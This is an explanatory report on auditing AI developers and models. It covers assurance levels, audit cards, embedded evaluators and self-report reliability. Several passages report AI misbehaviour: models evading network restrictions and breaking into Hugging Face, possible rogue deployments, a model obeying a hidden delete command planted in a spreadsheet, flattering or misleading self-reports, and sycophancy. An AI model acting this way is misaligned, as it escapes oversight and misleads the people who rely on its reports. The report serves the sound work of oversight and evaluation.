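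A supplier can also use confidentiality or security as an excuse to withhold evidence. The buyer can't tell a good reason from an excuse just by reading the supplier's answer, so it should record the claim as "not verified" and offer a less intrusive check, such as an on-site inspection. If the supplier refuses that too, a company buying brochure printing might accept the unverified answer, while a hospital sharing patient records should probably choose another supplier.

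## Using AI auditors on AI developers

Hospitals, banks and governments that buy from AI developers can send them the same security questionnaires they send other suppliers. These questionnaires are less useful for finding out whether a developer's models are dangerous, or whether the developer keeps them under control on its own premises. Most of the evidence on those questions is secret, partly because some of it would help attackers or competitors. An AI auditor assessing a leading developer from outside therefore works mainly with text that the developer wrote and chose to publish.

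### Who writes the public record

| Source | Who writes it | What an AI auditor could check | What it would have to believe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (the developer's rules for handling dangerous capabilities) | The developer | Whether the rules are specific and how they have changed | That staff follow them |
| System card (the report that accompanies a new model) | The developer, sometimes quoting outside testers | Whether it covers the promised tests, and some results, by repeating tests on the public model | Results for internal versions, and that no bad result is missing |
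| Survey answers | The developer | Whether they match the developer's other documents and the reports of any testers they name | Most statements about internal practice |
| Incident report | The developer or the victim | One party's account against the other's | That there were no other incidents |
| Outside test | An evaluator, often under a contract with the developer | The published method, results and terms of access | That the developer supplied the right model and records |
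| Staff account | A current or former employee | Dates and details that appear in other documents | Most of the rest |

The third column is smaller in practice because developers word many promises loosely. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's framework as promising evaluation by outside parties "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". A developer that never let in an outside evaluator could argue that it had kept either promise. An AI auditor that compares a developer's conduct with such a framework will rarely find a violation, so it should first list the promises that are too vague to break.

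In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects more broadly that developers don't make standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and a model's good results on published safety tests may mean only that its training taught it to pass them.

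One response is to make the claims more precise, since a vague claim such as "we take safety seriously" is almost impossible to disprove. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising each assessment around verifying or disproving a developer's safety claims. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, is now assessing four such claims at OpenAI. One is that models have not attempted subversion (secretly working against the company's controls) during internal use, which a single confirmed attempt would disprove.

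Incident reports are easiest to check when someone outside the company was affected. In 2026, OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face could examine its own systems for traces of the break-in, whereas OpenAI would have held all the records if the models had stayed inside its network.

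Employees can sometimes fill such gaps, but they may face retaliation for doing so. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* gives the company's side of a dispute that became public in October 2026. According to the Associated Press, one of the three, Tomek Korbak, reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. OpenAI said the dismissals weren't about safety concerns or speaking out. An AI auditor can't settle the dispute by comparing these statements, but it can avoid treating a lack of staff complaints as evidence that nothing is wrong.

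### Four assurance levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four assurance levels for audits of developers whose models are at most about a year behind the best. Each higher level gives the auditor more access and relies less on what the company says. Several co-authors work for evaluators that could carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the proposal.

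| Level | Time and rough cost | Main access | Reliance on the company's statements | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–$600,000 | Remote testing of several versions of a model, its written reasoning, some internal documents, a few interviews | Heavy; the auditor takes most statements at face value | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across departments | Mostly direct evidence, but the auditor assumes the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving it | Hidden systems, sophisticated fraud |
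| 3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | Any system, process or decision, and internal messages about safety | Little; the auditor assumes that the monitoring works | Tampering with the monitoring, collusion between several parties |
| 4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | All of the above, plus inspection of hardware and unannounced visits | None that matters; the auditor assumes the company may be cheating | Completely new ways of cheating |

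Suppose a developer's framework requires a safety committee to approve every new model before release. At level 1, the auditor reads the rule and asks staff whether they follow it. At level 2, it obtains the committee's decision on a particular model, checks that it is dated before the release, and repeats some of the tests the committee relied on. At level 3, it can watch the committee decide. At level 4, it also needs evidence that would be reliable even if the company tried to forge the records or run a second, undeclared model elsewhere.

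In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered level 1 achievable and expected level 2 to be achievable by mid-year. They recommended level 1 for all developers of such models and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Levels 3 and 4 need technology that doesn't fully exist yet, such as tamper-evident records of how a company uses its computing hardware.

An AI audit based only on a developer's answers is below level 1, because even a level 1 auditor tests the model. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other fields wouldn't call a level 1 engagement an audit at all. But a hospital choosing between three developers would have to pay $0.9 million to $1.8 million for a level 1 audit of each, so it will almost certainly rely on someone else's report or have a language model read the published documents. Either way, the hospital needs to know what the auditor had access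 to.

### Audit cards and a model conclusion

An *audit card* is a standard summary of how an evaluation was produced. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, based their template on 25 earlier works and interviews with ten experts. The template covers who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout the card, the auditors should justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

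Staufer and colleagues then scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, some by developers and some by outsiders. Each part of the card got 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for comprehensive information. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what they evaluated and 1.15 for describing how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for how the auditors were chosen and paid. Seven of the 20 gave any information about access, three gave any about selection or pay, and none gave comprehensive information about either.

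These scores measure how much a report discloses about a test, not how good the test is, so a weak test would score well if its report disclosed the weaknesses. Several evaluators have since become much more open about their terms.

For an AI audit based on answers alone, a completed card could look like this. The developer and the figures are invented.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | A consultancy ran a named version of a language model. One employee read the output. |
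| What | 40 written answers about safety testing, compared with the developer's framework and latest system card |
| How | The model looked for contradictions. In a trial beforehand, it found 24 of 30 that the consultancy had planted. |
| Access and resources | Documents only: no models, logs or staff. The work took two days. |
| Integrity | The developer chose the consultancy and paid it. A competitor of the developer built the language model. |
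| Review | The developer corrected two factual errors in the draft. Nobody else reviewed it. |

The conclusion should then claim no more than the card supports:

> The developer's answers agree with its published documents on 31 of 40 points and contradict them on 3. The documents don't address the other 6. The developer wrote both the answers and the documents, and nobody checked either against independent evidence. This review falls below AI Assurance Level 1. It gives no assurance that the safeguards exist or work, and it could not have detected deliberate concealment. It expires when the developer releases a new model or changes its framework.

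The conclusion doesn't use the word "compliant", which many readers would take to mean that someone had inspected the safeguards. The three contradictions are its most useful finding, because at least one statement in each pair must be wrong or out of date. The expiry condition matters more for an AI developer than for most suppliers, since a developer may replace its main model several times a year.

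### Assessments that use company statements

#### Two public indices

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, grades leading AI developers on their safety practices in its AI Safety Index. For the July 2025 edition, it sent the companies a survey. Among other things, it asked whether they had commissioned outside safety tests of a particular model before release, and if so from whom and on which risks.

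OpenAI answered yes and named the US and UK government AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. It said assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the candidates for release. This is a good question because an AI auditor can search for the named organisations' own reports on o3 and compare the accounts. But OpenAI also said it reports outside findings "where possible and relevant", and an auditor that has only the published findings can't tell what the company considered irrelevant.

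OpenAI later gave a similar account of GPT-5, which outside teams tested with their own methods in areas such as autonomy, deception and hacking ability. An outsider can learn from such a list which subjects were examined, but needs the evaluators' reports and the terms under which they worked to judge how thorough the testing was.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only whether a developer discloses particular information, for example about its training data, using 100 indicators. For the first edition, in 2023, the index's researchers searched for public information themselves. For the 2024 edition, they asked developers to submit reports, and the average score rose from 37 to 58. Developers disclosed previously unpublished information for an average of 16.6 indicators.

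The index got developers to reveal more, but a point for disclosure doesn't mean that the disclosed information is true. An AI auditor is well suited to checking disclosure, because it can tell from the documents alone whether a developer has stated how it collected its training data. A high score shouldn't be read as evidence of safe practice, which the index doesn't claim to measure.

#### METR's written questions

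METR has gone further by questioning a developer about its own safety arguments. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. METR then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation.

The next year, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen of METR's questions.

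METR still relied largely on Anthropic's statements about itself. But METR chose the questions and could follow up on vague answers, which makes a slanted answer harder to sustain. It could still have missed a false answer that was consistent with the rest of the evidence. METR (2026) also considered Anthropic's staff survey weak evidence because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

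Access to private documents can also expose framing in public ones. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the less certain private version. Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

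The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, so an AI auditor with only the public report would have found nothing wrong. But the statement omitted uncertainty that mattered to the conclusion. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

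#### Four developers and a silent exit

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to know whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one but couldn't make it hard to shut down.

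The companies had no right to approve the final report, though they could redact their own non-public information. They could also withdraw without anyone announcing it. In a similar project with ten companies, three of which have serious problems, two of those three could withdraw silently. The report would then describe eight companies, one of them with serious problems, and both readers and an AI auditor summarising the report would put the rate at about 13% instead of 30%.

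METR disclosed all of this, and also that it depends on good relationships with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Leaving out weak claims is ordinary editorial caution, but an evaluator that needs to be invited back may judge more unflattering claims to be weak.

### Evaluators inside the companies

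The Hugging Face break-in increased the pressure for closer inspection. In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised independent evaluators "employee-like" access to internal systems, documents and staff.

METR had already tried this twice, as Charnock and colleagues describe. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

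Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced longer-term access for METR in October. OpenAI followed in November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
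| Access | Office space, company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | A handful of models, selected safety tests, records of past runs, safety documents |
| Right to publish | Its risk assessments | Two reports | One report, over which it has editorial control |
| Company's right to redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
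| Further restriction | – | Information from staff conversations needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof | No published results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) is a source for some details of Anthropic's arrangement, and *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) gives the length of Apollo's pilot.

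#### What the public gets to see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early product of such access. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was allowed to reveal that the redactions affected important evidence, and its report includes a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

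That right is valuable because it helps readers see how much depends on METR's judgement, but it doesn't let anyone else check that judgement. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second expert could have read the same records and disagreed. A buyer's AI auditor could usefully mark every conclusion in such a report that depends on redacted evidence, but it would have to take those conclusions on trust.

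The restriction on Apollo's use of staff conversations brings self-attestation back into the audit. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo proves it another way. The rule protects OpenAI against a careless or mistaken remark, but it also lets OpenAI withhold confirmation of evidence against itself. If OpenAI does so, Apollo can disclose this and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

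Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not "employee-like". Transluce can ask for more access, and will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. It can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious limitation because outsiders have no other way to test those models. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people outside the company's management will read them.

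NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale. Von Arx said only two of the four assessors seem to be able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can request conversations with staff it hasn't pre-approved, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

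On Brundage and colleagues' scale, Transluce's pilot is as long as a level 1 audit and includes some of the documents of a level 2 audit. METR's position at Anthropic looks closer to level 2. Neither arrangement appears to include the level 3 auditor's authority to examine anything it considers relevant. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, detailed public reports at least every three months, and a rule that developers must give a specific reason for refusing any request.

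#### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has granted. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. A financial auditor with comparable personal ties might have to withdraw.

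None of this shows that METR's findings are wrong, and METR contradicted Anthropic on the early warning threshold, which is some evidence of independence. But the arrangements lack most of what made auditors more truthful in Gujarat, such as random assignment and payment from a central fund. The developers choose their evaluators. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace, but OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team.

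Goodfire's role is the furthest from an audit. It will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work could still make the models safer, but an audit card would help readers avoid counting it as a fourth independent opinion.

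### What the law demands

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to explain, with each new model, what part outside evaluators played, but it doesn't require an independent audit. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about whether a large developer follows its own framework, unless the statements were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith. The ban covers more than published documents, so a false answer to a buyer's questionnaire could also violate it.

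New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Like the Californian law, it requires safety frameworks and incident reports, and it penalises false statements. In both states the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million.

From 2028, Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law's main requirements (quoted in Charnock and colleagues). One of those requirements is to publish a framework that describes how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the framework promises outside evaluation only "as appropriate", an auditor who checks conduct against it may have little to enforce.

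Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to evaluate the models itself or through independent experts. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. A separate, voluntary code of practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models.

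The difference in penalties is large enough to affect whether a developer can expect to profit from a false answer. The American laws' main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of that. With a 2% chance of detection, the expected fine is at most $20,000. For a developer with a turnover of €10 billion, the EU's maximum fine is €300 million, so with the same chance of detection the expected fine could reach €6 million.

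The laws of California, New York and the EU have no rules specifically for audits by an AI. The Illinois clause requires the developer to retain a third party, so a developer couldn't satisfy it by running its own model on its own documents. The quoted wording doesn't prevent the third party from leaving the reading to a language model. Regulators or courts may have to decide whether an audit in which people only sign the model's report counts as the third party's own work.

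### When the audited company or a rival built the auditor

Most of the strongest language models come from the companies these audits would assess. A consultancy that uses Claude as its auditor is relying on a model trained by the audited party if it audits Anthropic, or by a competitor if it audits OpenAI.

The best-documented problem is that models tend to favour their own writing. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 judge summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries above those by other models and people, even when human judges considered the quality equal. Training a model to recognise its own text better also strengthened its preference. Those models are old, and the experiment did not test judgments of compliance. But a developer's staff presumably use its models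 to help draft documents and answers, so the same preference could affect an audit by one of those models.

A buyer can test for it by having models from companies A and B each write answers from the same fact sheets, then having both models audit all the answers. Suppose these are the pass rates:

| | Answers written by A's model | Answers written by B's model |
|---|---|---|
| A's model as auditor | 72% | 60% |
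| B's model as auditor | 58% | 54% |

A's model passes its own answers 12 points more often than B's. That isn't all favouritism, because B's model also passes A's answers 4 points more often, perhaps because they are clearer. If q is the general advantage of A's wording, and a and b are the two models' preferences for their own, then

q + a = 12 and q − b = 4

Subtracting gives a + b = 8, so the two auditors together add 8 points in favour of their own writing. The test can't show how many of those points come from each auditor. A buyer would need enough fact sheets to rule out noise.

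An AI auditor may favour its own maker, which is a different problem from favouring a writing style. To test for this, the buyer can swap the developers' names in otherwise identical answers and see whether the verdict changes. This test can miss some bias, because a model may recognise a developer from its products or policies. A model may also have learned about its maker partly from the maker's own publications, in which case its background knowledge isn't independent evidence.

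There is some evidence that rivals can assess each other fairly. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned in these tests than a Claude model, meaning that its behaviour was closer to what its developers intended. Anthropic therefore published a result that favoured its competitor. But the two companies had agreed to the exercise, people at both decided what to publish, and we can't tell from one result how a company would behave if a contract depended on the outcome.

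A rival's model also raises a confidentiality problem. If the auditor sends OpenAI's internal documents to Claude over the internet, the documents pass through a service that Anthropic runs. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers, avoids this, and the auditor can choose one from a company with no stake in the result. The best open models are some months behind the leading ones, so they may make more errors. Using one model from each rival instead would partly balance their preferences, but as with other panels, the models may make the same mistakes.

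### The case for AI auditors

AI developers produce far more records than people can read. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. If each could read 50 records of AI agents' work a day for 80 working days, they would read 24,000 in total. If OpenAI had a million such records and agents tried to evade their controls in 50 of them, a random sample of 24,000 would include about one of those 50.

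Suppose an AI auditor reads all one million records, flags 60% of the 50 real attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other records. The team would receive about 1,030 records, including 30 real attempts, and could read them all in under four days. This result depends heavily on the false alarm rate. If the AI auditor wrongly flagged 5%, the team would receive about 50,000 records, more than it could read during the whole pilot.

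Brundage and colleagues expect automation to make audits cheaper over time, although the savings may be spent on more thorough checks. Cheaper review would help most in auditing smaller developers, which may never attract a six-person team.

AI auditors may also be able to read records that no outsider is allowed to see. A human assessor who reads a secret training method can't forget it, which is one reason developers restrict access and require cooling-off periods. An AI auditor could run on the developer's own computers, read the internal messages that OpenAI's assessors can't see, answer an agreed list of questions, and then be deleted. Brundage and colleagues suggest having AI write summaries or analyses of information too sensitive to share directly.

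The form of the output determines how much confidential information can leak. Twenty yes-or-no answers contain at most 20 bits of information, enough to distinguish about a million possibilities but far too little to describe a training method. A page of free text could reveal much more. Even a single yes-or-no answer can be valuable if the question is about a trade secret, so the developer and the assessor should agree on the questions beforehand.

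The developer could still cheat by hiding some of the messages, altering the model or changing its answers. The assessor would need to watch the model run on the developer's computers and confirm that it is the agreed one, for example by comparing a digital fingerprint of its files. It is harder to check that no messages are missing. The assessor could ask several employees separately which channels they use to discuss safety, then check that the model received the messages from all of those channels.

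The closest thing to a trial of AI auditors so far is the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. There were so many records that METR and Redwood Research had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which Charnock and colleagues describe as "often-unreliable". This supports the argument about scale but also raises doubts about accuracy. The investigation didn't test whether an AI auditor can keep secrets, because the human investigators were on site and the agents only assisted them.

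A proper trial could be fairly small. A developer and an assessor could copy six months of the developer's internal messages, and the assessor could secretly add 30 invented ones about skipped safety tests or disabled monitors. An AI auditor would then search the copy and report only how many such messages it found, by type. The assessor would learn how many of the 30 the auditor missed, and the developer's security staff could try to reconstruct confidential details from the report.

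## Questioning the AI system about itself

An AI auditor can also question an AI system directly. The system's answers are called *self-reports*. For example, a hospital choosing an AI assistant for its staff might ask the assistant whether it ever invents dosages, or gives in when a user wrongly insists that it has made a mistake.

Unlike a supplier's engineer, who can look up how long patches took, a model usually has no record of its earlier conversations. Its answer about its own habits may come mostly from what it learned in training about AI assistants in general. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of, which can change how a model describes itself without changing what it does. The threat of a fine can't make a model check its answers, as it can with a company.

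But a model is much easier to test than a company, because a program can run thousands of conversations with it at little cost. If the model doesn't remember earlier conversations, it can't use them to prepare for later ones.

This suggests that, as a working rule, auditors should use a self-report to choose what to test and base the verdict on behaviour or logs. If a large, well-designed test contradicts the self-report, the auditor should trust the test. If the two agree, the self-report adds almost nothing. A self-report is most useful when it leads the auditor to run a test it would otherwise have skipped. Whether it does so depends on how much accurate information models can give about themselves.

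### How well models predict their own behaviour

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) studied nine models, testing three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. It used nine tests of behaviour such as lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and breaking company policies. The researchers measured how often each model misbehaved in each of the many situations in a test, then calculated how closely predictions from several sources correlated with those rates.

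| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves, after seeing the same questions | 0.35 |
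| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general. The largest models were no better than the smaller ones at identifying their own tendencies. An auditor deciding what to test should therefore look first at where other models have failed. This doesn't always help, because models sometimes differ too much. On one of the policy tests, neither other models' behaviour (−0.09) nor self-reports (0.01) had predictive value.

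*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) asked 18 models narrower questions of nine types. The questions included whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's answer, and how likely the model was to answer a question correctly or to use a certain feature in its code.

Just as always answering "yes" would have scored well on RecPlast's requirements, always predicting "no change" scores well if a model's answers rarely change. Zeng and colleagues therefore measured how much better each model predicted than a simple rule of that kind. The models had some skill but made basic mistakes. In one maths problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a misleading sentence would make no difference, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

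### Whether self-reports improve an audit

Zeng and colleagues also gave self-reports to an AI auditor. In each of 100 scenarios, the audited model answered three questions about what it was unsure of, what it might miss, and what would push it past its limits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the answers and then tried to provoke bad behaviour in a conversation of up to ten turns, during which the audited model had no memory of its answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the conversation without seeing the self-reports.

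The auditor got somewhat worse behaviour from the Llama and Qwen models when it had self-reports, but most of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers don't claim a clear benefit.

For the three open models in their original form, a judge model found that a predicted failure came true in 52% to 56% of scenarios. The auditor had read the predictions and could steer the conversation towards them, which weakens this as evidence of self-knowledge. There was also no comparison with predictions written by a different model.

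One scenario shows how a self-report can help an auditor. A specially trained version of GPT-OSS-20B was asked to process a staff spreadsheet in which someone had hidden a command to delete files. In its self-report, the model had listed the pressures that might make it run such a command, including urgency and repeated direct orders. The auditor used this report to invent a deadline and a story about an old system that ran commands from spreadsheets, and the model wrote a script that would execute the hidden command. The judge rated the model's behaviour 9 out of 10 for concern, compared with 2 when the auditor had no self-report. The original model scored 1 both times.

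Self-reports can also mislead an auditor. In a second experiment, models graded pieces of text, and Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve their grading instructions. For every model without special training, Claude did worse when it relied on the model's account of its own reasoning than when it saw the grading results. The models cited conflicts in the instructions that didn't affect their grades.

A model's admission of a weakness is less reliable than a supplier's, because the weakness may only sound plausible. The auditor should test admissions as well as denials.

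### Answers that make a good impression

When Blandfort and Pawar asked about harmful behaviour, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Changing the format of the question can reduce this gap, which resembles social desirability bias in people.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, had nine models play 50 invented people with known personalities. Each model completed a personality questionnaire for each person under two instructions, one to answer honestly and one to make a really good impression. For each trait, the researchers calculated

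d = average change in score / standard deviation of the changes

counting a change as positive if it made the person look better. If scores rose by 0.6 on average and the standard deviation was 0.4, d would be 1.5. The researchers treated anything up to 0.2 as negligible and advised against using a questionnaire with a value above 0.5.

When the models rated statements one at a time on a seven-point scale, every model's scores showed consistently large shifts in the flattering direction on all five traits. The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs matched for how desirable they sounded, such as "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". The models had to indicate which statement described the person better, and by how much. This typically reduced the shift to between negligible and moderate, although some models still shifted noticeably. The pairs were somewhat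 worse at recovering the assigned personalities, perhaps partly because they produced 30 answers instead of 60.

The models were told to impress, so the experiment doesn't show how much they flatter themselves without that instruction. It also compared their answers with invented personalities, not with the models' own behaviour.

An auditor can still borrow the method. The question "Do you ever invent sources?" has an obviously acceptable answer, but "Are you more likely to invent a source or to overlook a mistake in a calculation?" doesn't if people consider the two faults equally bad. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests, asking models which of two situations was more likely to produce a behaviour gave a correlation of 0.22, compared with 0.04 for asking directly. Such answers can help the auditor prioritise tests, but they can't show how often a fault occurs.

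### Changing the answer without changing the behaviour

Even if a model's self-reports match its behaviour today, they may not after an update. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* by altering the internal calculations of four mid-sized open models. A model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. Adding a fixed pattern, called a *direction*, to those numbers can make the model more or less inclined to do something.

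The researchers built directions for risk-taking from several sources and measured their effects on two questionnaires and two games. In the games, a player can win more by turning over another card or pumping a balloon further, but risks losing.

- Directions built from descriptions of personalities changed the self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but changed behaviour in none of the 40 combinations tested with the games.
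- Directions built from the models' own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, with only weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports.
- Directions built from instructions to take or avoid risks often changed both. But when the researchers removed the parts linked to superficial cues, such as a preference for larger quantities, only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained.

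The researchers could also combine directions to push self-reports and behaviour in opposite ways. This worked in 69% to 89% of attempts, depending on the model. A model could therefore describe itself as more cautious while taking more risks.

The experiment shows that a model's self-description and its behaviour can change separately, though it covered only one trait and simple games. A developer could, perhaps unintentionally, train a model to sound more careful without making it more careful. The experiment doesn't show that any developer has done this. An auditor should still repeat its behavioural tests after an update, even if the model's answers about itself haven't changed.

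### Comparing self-descriptions with logs

Conversations alone may not settle claims about the software around a model. In *Where the Evidence Lives*, Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026) audited Lita, an AI companion they had built and run for about a month with nine colleagues. Lita stored facts about its users, observations about their habits, and notes about how it was changing itself. The researchers compared claims about Lita with users' ratings, the stored records and the source code.

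| Claim | Users' view | Records | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lita is sensitive to sound | 72% of the rating scale | Sound-related words in 18.2% of its unprompted messages and 3.5% of users' messages | Supported |
| It remembers past conversations | 67% | All 253 stored facts kept | Supported |
| It understands users' interests | 50% | 74% of observations discarded, none ever reinforced | Planned learning never happened; other forms of understanding unresolved |
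| Conversations change it | 1 of 9 agreed | The process for combining its notes never ran | Planned process never happened; other forms of change unresolved |

The cause was a programming mistake. The software was supposed to compare each new note with older ones and strengthen those that matched. It split notes into words at the spaces, but Japanese isn't normally written with spaces between words, so the software treated each note as one long word. A match required three shared words, so no notes matched. Lita also lost the most information about the person who talked to it most. It kept 12 of 61 observations about that person, compared with 10 of 15 about the person who talked to it least.

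An AI auditor with access to the database could have found the problem with one query. Lita had written 586 observations and notes in the two faulty stores, and every one still had its starting confidence of 0.3. Users could notice when Lita forgot something, but they couldn't see that it wasn't accumulating knowledge as designed.

This was a small study of one system by the people who built it, and they couldn't link the anonymous ratings to individual users' logs. Their "unresolved" category is still worth copying, just as a buyer should record some of a supplier's claims as "not verified". The auditor also has to consider who controls the logs, as with a supplier's records.

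### A model that says it never gives in

*Sycophancy* is a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one test, Blandfort and Pawar asked Llama-3.3-70B how often it would abandon a correct answer if the user pushed back. It answered 0%, but its measured rate varied by subject, so 0% can't have been right for every subject.

Suppose the hospital's candidate assistant gives the same answer. The auditor could test it as follows:

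1. Define a failure as replacing a correct answer after a user objects without offering a reason or new evidence.
2. Choose medical questions with known answers, including topics on which other models often give in. Ask the assistant which of two topics is more likely to cause trouble, and add the ones it picks.
3. Put each question to the assistant in a new conversation, and keep 300 that it answers correctly.
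4. Object to each correct answer in five ways, such as expressing mild doubt or claiming to be a senior doctor, using a separate conversation for each.
5. Run the same number of conversations in which the user only asks the assistant to repeat its answer. This measures how often it changes for no reason.
6. Add some questions that the assistant gets wrong, and correct it with good evidence. An assistant that never changes its mind would pass the other steps but could be dangerous.

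The auditor should ask for the self-report in a separate session from the test. According to *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), sycophancy can look well controlled when both take place in the same session, but the agreement between the self-report and the test results collapses when the sessions are separate.

Suppose the assistant reports that it never gives in to objections (0%), but it changes 90 of 1,500 correct answers after an objection (6%) and 15 of 1,500 when asked to repeat itself (1%). Objections then account for about five percentage points, and the assistant's claim is false. The verdict should include both measured rates and leave out the reported 0%.

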